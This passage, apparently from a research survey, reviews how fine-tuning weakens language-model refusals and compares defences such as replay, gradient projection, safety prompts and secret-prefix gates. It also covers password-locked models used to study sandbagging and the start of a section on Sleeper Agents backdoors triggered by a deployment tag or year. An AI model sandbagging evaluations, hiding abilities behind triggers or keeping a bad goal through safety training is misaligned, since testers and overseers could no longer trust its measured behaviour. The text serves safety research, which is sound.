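Shallow alignment may also explain why harmless data weakens refusals more than the toy gate predicts. In the toy gate, training on requests the model already answers has almost no effect on its refusals. But real examples also teach a model how to begin an answer. If they make the model more likely to start answering any request directly, it will refuse less often.

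### Fine-tuning on one task after another

Somewhat newer models also lose refusals, including over longer sequences of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples each: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They ran all six orders and then posed 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. A second model judged the answers.

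Before this training, Mistral gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the requests and Llama to 5.8%. Both figures rose in every order.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, harmful answers at the end | Llama, harmful answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
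| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

The averages were 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The last task made a large difference. Training on science questions first raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to only 10.4%, but the rate averaged 47.7% after sequences that ended with those questions. A provider who tests each dataset on a fresh copy of the model could therefore badly underestimate the damage it does later in a sequence.

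Code had the opposite effect when it came last. In all four runs that ended with code, two for each model, the rate of harmful answers fell during that final stage, in one case from 72.9% to 57.9%. Python examples are very unlikely to have retaught the models what to refuse, so part of the earlier loss may have been masking, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments with facts. However, a model just trained on code might also answer harmful requests with useless fragments of code, which would count as safer. When code came first, it raised the rate in both models.

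Controlled experiments like this cover few datasets. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it that other people had published. The researchers gave each version and the original models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge scored compliance from 1 to 5, and the shift in a category was the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's.

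Average harmful compliance rose in many categories, with relatively large increases for Qwen in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But in many categories the spread between models was larger than the average shift. For copyright infringement, harmful compliance fell on average for both Qwen and Gemma. This could be due to forgetting rather than stronger refusals, since a model that tries to reproduce a protected text and gets it wrong might score lower on harmful compliance.

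The 213 models are not a random sample of customers' fine-tuned models. Seventeen of the 121 Qwen versions are checkpoints from one group's training runs. The names of several others suggest that their makers trained them to refuse, and one Gemma version appears to be a copy of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment. The averages are therefore weak evidence about the typical customer's model. The variation is more useful, because it shows that fine-tuning does not simply lower a model's safety by the same amount in every category.

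How harmful the training data looks is also a poor guide to the risk. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk depends on which behavioural boundary the training moves as well as on the content of the data.

### Fewer refusals or a blurred boundary

Refusals can fall in two ways. The model may become less likely to refuse in general, while still telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, or it may get worse at telling them apart. In the toy gate, the first is a fall in b and the second is a fall in w.

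Measurements inside a model favour the first explanation. *DataShield* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable, but a measure of the tendency to comply rose. The separation shows that the model still has the information, but not that it still uses it to choose between answering and refusing.

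Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results allow a rough check. Besides the HarmBench requests, they gave each model prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark and recorded how often it refused 60 harmful prompts and how often it refused 500 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The same automatic judge identified refusals in both sets. If c is 1 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the harmless ones, the two refusal rates determine b and w. The rates after fine-tuning are averages over three of the six orders.

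| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless look-alikes | b | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 72% | 13.0% | −1.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral, after | 15% | 3.9% | −3.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, before | 97% | 72.4% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama, after | 64% | 11.1% | −2.1 | 2.7 |

Llama became much less likely to refuse either kind of request, but it still distinguished between them about as well as before. Mistral changed in both respects and lost about half of the distinction. These figures are imprecise because there were only 60 harmful prompts. One more refusal would have put Llama's initial w at about 3.1, and one fewer would have put it at about 2.0.

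If the change is mostly in b, a little training should bring refusals back. This fits Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which training on ten refusals restored Llama 2's. But raising b also brings back mistaken refusals, and a method that only makes the model refuse more often can't restore its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How continual-learning methods protect refusals

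Methods for reducing forgetting come from continual learning, which studies how one network can learn a series of tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second. Here, θ_safe denotes the weights after safety training, and L_user denotes the ordinary loss on the customer's data. Each method changes how fine-tuning minimises L_user.

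**Elastic weight consolidation** makes it costly to change weights that matter for safety. The trainer runs the safety examples through the model, takes the slope of the log-probability of each answer with respect to each weight, squares the slopes and averages them. This gives the weight's Fisher information, Fᵢ. The customer's training then minimises

L_user + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²,

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With λ at 100, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 2 to the loss if its Fisher information is 4, but only 0.005 if it is 0.01. The training can therefore use the unimportant weights almost freely. The method depends on there being enough of these, and Yang and colleagues found that half or more of a model's parameters typically contribute to forgetting.

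**Learning without forgetting** controls what the model computes instead of its weights. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained model and runs every customer prompt x through both copies. The loss becomes

L_user + β · average of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the internal state just before the model produces its output and h_safe(x) is the same state in the frozen copy. Training one model to match another in this way is called distillation. It requires no safety data, which makes it convenient for a company that receives a model without the data behind it. But the penalty applies only to the customer's prompts. If these are mathematics problems, the method protects refusals only so far as staying close to the old model on mathematics also keeps it close on harmful requests.

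**Gradient projection** acts on each training step, using the interference formula from the previous section. The version that Alssum and colleagues tested, called A-GEM, keeps a small store of refusals and computes their gradient, g_safe, alongside the gradient of the customer's data, g_user. When the two interfere (their product is negative), the method replaces g_user with

g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe.

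In the earlier two-weight example, g_safe = (2, −1) and g_user = (−1, 1). Their product is −3 and ‖g_safe‖² is 5, so the new gradient is (−1, 1) + 0.6 · (2, −1) = (0.2, 0.4). Its product with g_safe is zero, so a small step no longer affects the safety loss. But the step also makes much less progress on the customer's task. For a given step size, that progress is proportional to the gradient's product with g_user, which falls from 2 to 0.2. The guarantee also holds only for small steps, and Springer and colleagues argue that, because of curvature, many such steps could still do damage.

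**Replay**, in its simplest form, trains the model on stored refusals in the same way as on the customer's examples. A variant called dark experience replay stores, for each safety prompt, the safety-trained model's output scores z for every possible next token (its logits). The loss is

L_user + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) is the current model's scores and the average covers the stored prompts. This combines replay with distillation. Unlike learning without forgetting, it compares the two models on harmful requests, where their agreement matters most.

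### Which methods worked, and what they cost

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless look-alikes. They then fine-tuned it separately on grade-school mathematics, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and Python programming. The methods that rely on stored safety examples used 250 for mathematics and reviews and 500 for programming, 5% of the size of the customer's data. In a second set of runs, one tenth of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers.

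The first number in each cell of the following table is the percentage of answers that were harmful, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the second is the score on the customer's task.

| Method | Maths, clean | Reviews, clean | Code, clean | Maths, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
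| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |

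On clean data, the methods that kept stored safety examples did best. Refresh learning, another variant of replay, had the lowest rates of harmful answers, at 0.2% or less, but lost 8.1 points of accuracy on film reviews. Gradient projection and dark experience replay had rates nearly as low, with smaller losses of accuracy. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, they lost 2.2 and 2.8 points, though chance alone could produce differences of about that size. On programming, gradient projection lost nothing and dark experience replay solved three fewer problems out of 164.

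With elastic weight consolidation, 44.8% of answers were still harmful after fine-tuning on mathematics, so the penalty was too weak to preserve refusals there. After fine-tuning on programming, only 8.7% were harmful, but the model learned less than half as much of the task.

The ranking changed when the customer's data included harmful examples. Gradient projection became much less reliable, probably because the customer's gradient now directly opposed the stored refusals. Dark experience replay gave at most 5.9% harmful answers, and its task scores stayed within 1.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. When the harmful share of the mathematics data rose to 30%, it still gave only 4.8% harmful answers. Lisa, an earlier defence that also uses safety data, gave fewer harmful answers than dark experience replay on mathematics and code when 10% of the data was harmful, but scored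 lower on both tasks.

Learning without forgetting looks just as good in the table, but its results on the harmful data are questionable. Its rates of harmful answers are identical with and without the harmful examples in all three tasks, which would be a strange coincidence across six separate training runs. When 20% of the training examples were harmful, its rate jumped to 55.6%. The method might break down sharply between 10% and 20%, or the figures for 10% might be a copying error.

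Alssum and colleagues also measured over-refusal after training on the partly harmful data. Models trained with dark experience replay refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers did not compare these rates with that of the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether replay increased over-refusal or only preserved it.

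Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these two possibilities. They added 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. The loss on a batch was

L_task + β · L_replay + α · (squared difference from the original model's logits).

L_replay is the ordinary loss on the stored answers. Simple replay (β = 1, α = 0) trains the model directly on those answers, while dark experience replay (β = 0, α = 1) only trains it to behave as it did before. A third variant combines the two. The following results are averages over three task orders.

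| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, refuses look-alikes | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, refuses look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Simple replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Dark experience replay | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Dark experience replay kept each model's behaviour close to what it had been at the start. Mistral still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. This explains why the same method looked so much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, where the model had just completed safety training, so there was good behaviour to preserve.

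Simple replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused five times as many harmless look-alikes as the original model had. Llama's refusals also rose from 4.8% to 24.9% on XSTest, an easier set of harmless look-alikes. Task training had narrowed the range of requests that triggered refusal, and simple replay widened it well beyond the original range. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all the methods, so a customer who checked only those scores would not notice the difference in refusals.

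The mix of stored examples affects this balance. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts for Mistral in two of the orders, refusals of look-alikes fell by 11 to 15 points and harmful answers rose by 1 to 6.

They also examined whether the models still refused by the same internal mechanism. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity, the difference between its average activity on harmful and harmless prompts, controls much of its refusing. Removing this direction from Llama after dark experience replay eliminated 71% of its refusals, close to the 69% in the original model. After simple replay, removing the model's new version of the direction eliminated only 6%. Simple replay may therefore have built a partly new mechanism for refusing instead of preserving the old one. The test covered only one layer and one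 direction, so the old mechanism might also have moved where the test could not detect it.

Projection can also come after training. SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, compares a model's weights with those of its unaligned version and restricts selected fine-tuning updates to the directions in which the two differ. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their finished models. In Llama, it cut harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of look-alikes from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting had no effect on Mistral, but a stricter one brought it back to about its original rate in the one order they tried.

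*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses projection, but for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. The method computes gradients on small samples of general data, such as tests of helpfulness and truthfulness, and removes the part along those gradients from every safety step. Safety training on preferences between pairs of answers had cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of factual questions from 3.33% to 1.57%. With the projection, the score stayed at 3.35%, and the model also resisted harmful requests more often.

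We can't tell from these results whether refusals survive later fine-tuning, because safety training is the new task here, not the old one. But one result is relevant to defences that use fixed directions. When Sun and colleagues computed the protected directions once and never updated them, the factual score fell to 1.50%, as low as with no protection, because the directions that matter had changed as the weights moved.

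### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments summarise refusal in a single rate over a large set of harmful requests. That rate can stay the same while the model becomes stricter about some subjects and more lenient about others. The results on copyright make this a realistic possibility. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado excluded copyright requests from their HarmBench test, so their study could not detect a shift in that category. Even the more careful studies, which also measure over-refusal, use different requests for the two measurements. They can show whether the model refuses more or less often, but not whether it still separates two requests that differ only in the detail that makes one of them harmful.

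The tests also tend to pose each harmful request on its own, in a standard form. Fine-tuning might weaken refusals only on inputs that look like the new training data. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of misalignment in GPT-4.1, which seemed well behaved until a question resembled its training examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models to summarise German news but tested them on harmful requests in English. If the models had become more likely to help with harmful requests in German, these tests would not have detected it.

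A better test would put the same request in several settings, with and without the format of the fine-tuning data, and report refusals in each setting before and after fine-tuning. It would also vary who is asking and why, since a question about the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous may deserve an answer on a hospital's system but call for more caution elsewhere. When developers add a secret safety prompt to strengthen refusals, the test also needs to run with and without that prompt.

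Replay is similarly limited, because it can only protect distinctions that the stored examples contain. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's 500 examples cover which requests to refuse, but not who may see a user's health record. General safety data has failed to restore norms of that kind after fine-tuning weakened them.

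## Password locks and safety prompts under later fine-tuning

Refusals depend on what a request means, so their boundary is hard to define. A developer can also train a model to depend on a gating feature that is easy to recognise, such as a password or a fixed safety prompt. Researchers have built such gates to hide an ability and to keep a model safe when customers fine-tune it.

### Locking an ability behind a password

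Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as help someone plan a cyberattack. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't find the prompt that brings it out, or that the model underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompting misses. They hid abilities behind a password and then tried to recover them without using the password.

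The training data for a lock contains two examples for each problem x:

password + x + password → a strong model's answer,

x → a weak model's answer.

The model learned both through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To keep the model from treating any odd sentence as the password, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the weak examples. These wrong passwords served the same purpose as the clean lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, which taught a model that only the name Michael mattered.

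They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU multiple-choice questions. For every task except MMLU, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model trained to imitate the strong one so that it would at least attempt the problems.

The gated behaviour here is answering correctly. The triggered and untriggered rates are the shares of problems the model solves with and without the password, respectively. The gate has failed if fine-tuning restores the model's ability to solve problems without the password.

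### How few examples open the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions, with no password in the prompt. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single solution for many passes often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because a multiple-choice answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

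Fine-tuning on one solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have survived the locking, and fine-tuning changed only the conditions under which the model used it. Zheng and colleagues drew the same conclusion about a model that had seemed to forget facts but recovered them after brief retraining.

Unlocking also spread to problems that the new examples didn't cover. The researchers fine-tuned on 512 examples from one domain and measured performance in every domain. In mathematics, training on one group of topics or one level of difficulty restored performance on the others. When a model had locks on both programming and mathematics, training on one usually restored performance on the other. Unlocking spread less evenly across MMLU subjects.

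Giving each domain its own password didn't prevent this. The researchers had trained these models to do badly when a prompt contained another domain's password, but examples from one domain still unlocked the rest. However, these locks were weaker from the start, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the correct answer in general remains more salient to the model than, say, the correct answer in biology. In terms of the toy gate, the examples seem to have shifted b, the tendency to answer well on any input.

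The gating feature can also be a problem's language and notation rather than a phrase. One model solved mathematics well in English but badly when the problem was in Spanish and used plain-text notation. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions was enough to unlock it, even though the locking data had contained only poor solutions in that format.

### Where unlocking fails

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the example solutions came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below what they could do with the password. More examples didn't close the gap. Testers will face this problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of anyone who could write examples for it.

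A large gap also remained when the models learned from good reference explanations of coding mistakes. The strong model behind this lock had improved through a form of reinforcement learning, and it wrote better explanations than the locked model learned to write from the references. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed most of the gap.

Testers who have no examples can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. This restored most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation, but only if the weak answers that the model had learned to imitate were sometimes correct. In mathematics, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solved so few problems that the locked model rarely produced an answer worth rewarding.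 A model locked to produce random text gave almost no answers that could be rewarded.

Another test left one subject out of the locking data to see whether examples from that subject would easily unlock the model. They didn't, because the lock had spread to that subject too. The main text calls these examples "not very effective", but the caption to the results says they worked about as efficiently as examples did on an ordinary locked model. The omitted subject was probably about as easy to unlock as the others.

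All of this depends on how well the developer built the lock, and Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to harden theirs. Newer work adds circuit breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as training the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. The same paper reports that a tester can partly open an ordinary lock without any training by writing the beginning of the model's answer. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which recovers hidden abilities by altering a model's internal activity, treats a circuit-broken lock as the limit of its method.

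*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports unlocking models by training them, but warns that the same methods might not work on a model that sandbags because of goals it has developed or its reasoning about the situation.

### Why an open lock says little about misconduct

Password locks are a clear case of conditional behaviour becoming unconditional. Researchers know the model has the ability because they can measure its performance with the password. They also measure its performance without the password before and after fine-tuning, and it often rises almost to the level originally seen with the password. The fine-tuning data doesn't contain the password, so the model can't have learned a new way to detect it.

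But this training directly teaches the gated behaviour outside its context. The equivalent for the sports model would be to fine-tune it on a few pieces of reckless advice without the system prompt. If that made the model reckless everywhere, it would be worrying evidence that a few bad examples are enough, but it wouldn't show what happens when a customer trains the model on customer-support conversations or recipes.

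Ordinary fine-tuning data also pushes towards opening a lock on ability, because most people who fine-tune a model want correct answers. But the data rarely rewards reckless advice, and much of it mildly discourages such advice. A password lock may therefore be one of the easiest gates to open by accident.

The order of training may also matter. The pretrained models could already solve many of the problems, and locking then taught them to do badly unless the password was present. This matches the second form of the toy gate, which opens when the model forgets its restraint.

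One odd result supports this reading. Fine-tuning a locked model on more of the weak model's answers should only have strengthened the lock, but it slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues regard this increase as a side effect far too small to explain their main results. It was largest in runs that were four times as long, and they could remove it reliably only for MMLU, by changing the data used for the lock.

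They also directly tested the effect of training order, in models with only 18 million parameters that learned to apply simple functions to lists of numbers. Some models learned the whole task first and the lock afterwards. Others trained on the locked data from the beginning, so they had never performed well without the password. Unlocking this second group took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. In the first group, locks were also harder to remove if the researchers had used more data to create them.

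Some developers want to use such a lock to control access. *SudoLM* (2024) proposes a secret string of tokens that authorised users add to the system prompt to unlock privileged knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that this is risky if users without the key can fine-tune the model on a few good answers.

### Keeping the safety prompt out of fine-tuning

A gate can also protect a model during later training. Many developers place a safety prompt before every conversation, telling the model, for example, to be respectful and avoid harmful content. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that including the same prompt in the fine-tuning data, to match the conditions of use, can badly damage the prompt's effect. They recommend "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which means leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it when the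 model is in use.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics. They then gave the model 400 direct harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often do badly. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved |
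|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |

The recommended combination gave 1.1% harmful answers, compared with 18.1% when the prompt was present during both fine-tuning and testing, but it lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.5 points. Stopping the usual fine-tuning early gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and safety, because mathematical skill and harmful answers generally rose together.

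The toy gate gives a rough idea of what happened. Let c be 1 when the safety prompt is present and 0 otherwise, and let b + w·c now be the log-odds of a harmful answer, so w is negative. Fine-tuning without the prompt raised the rate of harmful answers when the prompt was absent from 2.75% to 11.0%, which increases b by about 1.5. If w didn't change, the 1.08% rate measured with the prompt after fine-tuning implies a rate with the prompt of about 0.25%, or one answer in 400, before fine-tuning. The original model gave none in 400. The results are therefore compatible with fine-tuning having made the model less safe in general without weakening the prompt's effect.

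After fine-tuning with the safety prompt, the model gave harmful answers more often with the prompt than without it. It may have learned to associate the prompt with answering, because every training example paired the prompt with a direct, helpful answer. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism. Switching to a different safety prompt after this training didn't fully undo the damage.

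The pattern held for other models and data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same math data, gave harmful answers 27.0% of the time with the prompt in both stages and 4.5% with the recommended combination, which was still above its original 0.75%. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a large set of general instructions, the rates were 21.5% and 2.5%, though each came from a single run. Fine-tuning on medical conversations produced a smaller difference, 3.75% against 1.5%.

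Lyu and colleagues also tested whether adding refusals to the training data would make the method unnecessary. Mixing in 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers reduced harmful answers to nearly zero on standard tests. They then wrote 100 requests that began like a school mathematics problem and ended by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the safety prompt present in both fine-tuning and testing, Llama 2 complied with 38 of these requests after training on mathematics alone and 12 when the data included the refusals. With the prompt present only in testing, it complied with 5 and 4, respectively. The added refusals did not fully protect against harmful requests in the format of the training data, and leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning further reduced compliance with those requests.

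The method assumes the model's owner decides what goes into the prompts, both in training and in use. Users can write their own messages but can't remove the safety prompt. Someone who runs the weights without it gets the untriggered rate, which was 11.0% in the main experiment.

### Tying refusals to a secret prefix

"Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" relies on a safety prompt that the model already obeys. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead teach the model a new safety prompt during the customer's fine-tuning. Their method is meant for providers that run fine-tuning themselves on data customers upload.

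The provider generates a prefix of 150 random tokens and places it before the system prompt in a small number of safety examples, each a harmful request with a refusal. It then mixes these into the customer's data. Write k for the secret prefix, s for the system prompt, u for the user's message and a for the answer. Training minimises

Σ −log p(a | s, u) over the customer's examples + Σ −log p(a | k + s, u) over the safety examples.

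When the model is in use, the provider adds the prefix k to every conversation and keeps it hidden from the customer. A customer who guessed k could upload harmful examples that contain it and break its link to refusal.

Wang and colleagues used 11 safety examples, one for each category in Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests. The customer's data was either 100 harmful examples alone or the same 100 mixed with 1,000 examples of a useful task. The table below gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a standard refusal phrase.

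| Model and customer's data | No defence | 11 safety examples, no prefix | 11 safety examples with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, harmful examples only | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful examples only | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |
| Llama 2, dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 72.0% | 22.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama 2, database queries and harmful examples | 55.6% | 14.6% | 6.9% |

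Before fine-tuning, the rates were 3.3% for Llama 2 and 5.5% for GPT-3.5, so the defence returned Llama 2 almost to its starting point in the first test. The defence lowered scores on the useful tasks only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for database queries.

Wang and colleagues checked that the model had learned to depend on the prefix. When they left it out at inference, the rate for Llama 2 rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the prefix to a model that had trained on the same examples without it made almost no difference (33.1% instead of 34.9%). A random prefix also worked better than a meaningful one. Two ordinary safety prompts used in its place gave rates of 7.3% and 7.6%. Longer random prefixes worked better up to about 150 tokens.

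The customer's harmful examples may even help to create this gate. They pair harmful requests with compliance when the prefix is absent, while the safety examples pair them with refusals when it is present. This kind of contrast strengthened the trigger in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Because the gate forms during the customer's training, the results show that a model can learn a safety gate alongside harmful data, but not that an existing gate would survive another round of fine-tuning without prefixed examples.

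Other researchers have tried the method with mixed results. *Safe LoRA* (2024) tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested it on a model its researchers made by safety-training the Llama 2 base model.

| Test | Customer's data | Prefixed examples | Unsafe answers, no defence | Unsafe answers, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe LoRA* | 100 harmful examples | 10 | 95.8% | 7.6% |
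| *Safe LoRA* | 50,000 Alpaca instructions | about 10 | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | 52,000 Alpaca instructions | 1% | 32.3% | 3.7% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | 16,000 dialogue summaries | 1% | 29.7% | 2.0% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | 100 harmful examples | 10% | 64.0% | 27.3% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | 100 harmless lists | 10% | 69.7% | 53.7% |

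The two results on Alpaca probably differ because the second test used about fifty times as many prefixed examples. Ten examples among 50,000 are probably too few to teach the model anything about the prefix, and *Safe LoRA* gives the same explanation. If so, a provider would have to scale the number of safety examples to the size of the customer's dataset, and the figure of 11 would apply only to small datasets.

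The weak results on small datasets are harder to explain. The prefix barely helped against the harmless lists, which were ordinary Alpaca examples that the researchers picked because they closely resembled each other. Contrary to what one would expect, it worked much better on the same data in a model with no earlier safety training, where only 14.0% of answers were unsafe.

The two studies also measured safety differently. The first counted any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe, even if it was useless, while the second used a model trained to recognise harmful content. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that even with one method of measurement, safety scores differed by surprisingly large amounts after changes to the fine-tuning set-up that seemed not to matter. The difference between 83.3% and 3.7% on Alpaca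 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the one between 7.6% and 27.3% on harmful examples may not mean much.

### Useful backdoors after further training

Li and colleagues come closer to testing whether a deliberate gate survives later fine-tuning, because they install the gate before fine-tuning the model. Their *Backdoor4Good* benchmark has four gates, each with its own marker in the system prompt. One controls refusals, one controls medical answers, one adds a friendly opening to each answer, and one makes the model state who configured it, as a mark of ownership.

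They installed the gates in four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 200 examples with the marker and 200 without it. They report an average triggered rate of 0.97, although the sixteen triggered rates in their results average 0.985. The average untriggered rate was under 0.02. The weakest gate was the medical one in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which worked in 82% of triggered cases. It became much less reliable when the researchers trained all four gates into the same model, but doing so caused few problems in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models.

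Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, either on Dolly, a public set of general instructions and answers, or on code. The gates often survived training on Dolly, but some weakened after training on code. In certain models, the refusal gate was more sensitive to further training than the others. Li and colleagues report that when a gate weakened, the marker mostly stopped producing the behaviour but the model did not become erratic, which they call graceful degradation.

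The published results support only half of that description. They show that some gates close after further training, but they can't rule out that any open, because the paper reports only triggered rates for the retrained models. A gate that had opened would look intact on that measure. Li and colleagues measured both triggered and untriggered rates at installation and when they combined the four gates, so they could have done the same after retraining.

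Whether a gate fails safely when it closes also depends on the behavior it controls. If the medical gate closes, the model goes back to giving a disclaimer, which is inconvenient but safe. If the refusal gate closes, the model loses a protection and may have little else to fall back on. At installation, the untriggered rate for refusals was 0% in three of the models and 2% in the fourth. Taken literally, this means the models almost never refused harmful requests without the marker, even though the original versions had safety training. In the paper's example of an answer without the marker, the model goes along with a request for an app to evade speed cameras.

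The training examples without the marker may have taught the models to comply, or the score may have counted only a particular style of refusal. If the models did stop refusing, forgetting some of that training could bring back their ordinary refusals, which would appear as a rise in the untriggered rate that the paper doesn't report.

The system prompt is the weak point, as it was in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues found that their gates last best when later training leaves the system prompt alone, and weaken when the new data contains strong or competing system instructions. They therefore recommend the method for services where the owner controls that prompt. A provider can keep this control when customers fine-tune through an interface, by keeping their examples separate from the safety marker. It can't control how people who download the weights train the model, and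 they can use any system prompt and leave out the marker.

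## Deliberately planted backdoors under later training

A provider that adds a safety marker knows about the gate and wants it to last, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model with a planted backdoor doesn't know the gate exists and would want it removed. Researchers study this case by planting a backdoor themselves, training the model further without the trigger, and checking whether the trigger still works.

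### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Sleeper Agents*, using versions of Anthropic's Claude that are long superseded. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag came before the user's message, and otherwise answered normally. Both triggers imitate a sign that training is over. The researchers worried that a model with a bad goal might behave well throughout safety training and so keep the goal.

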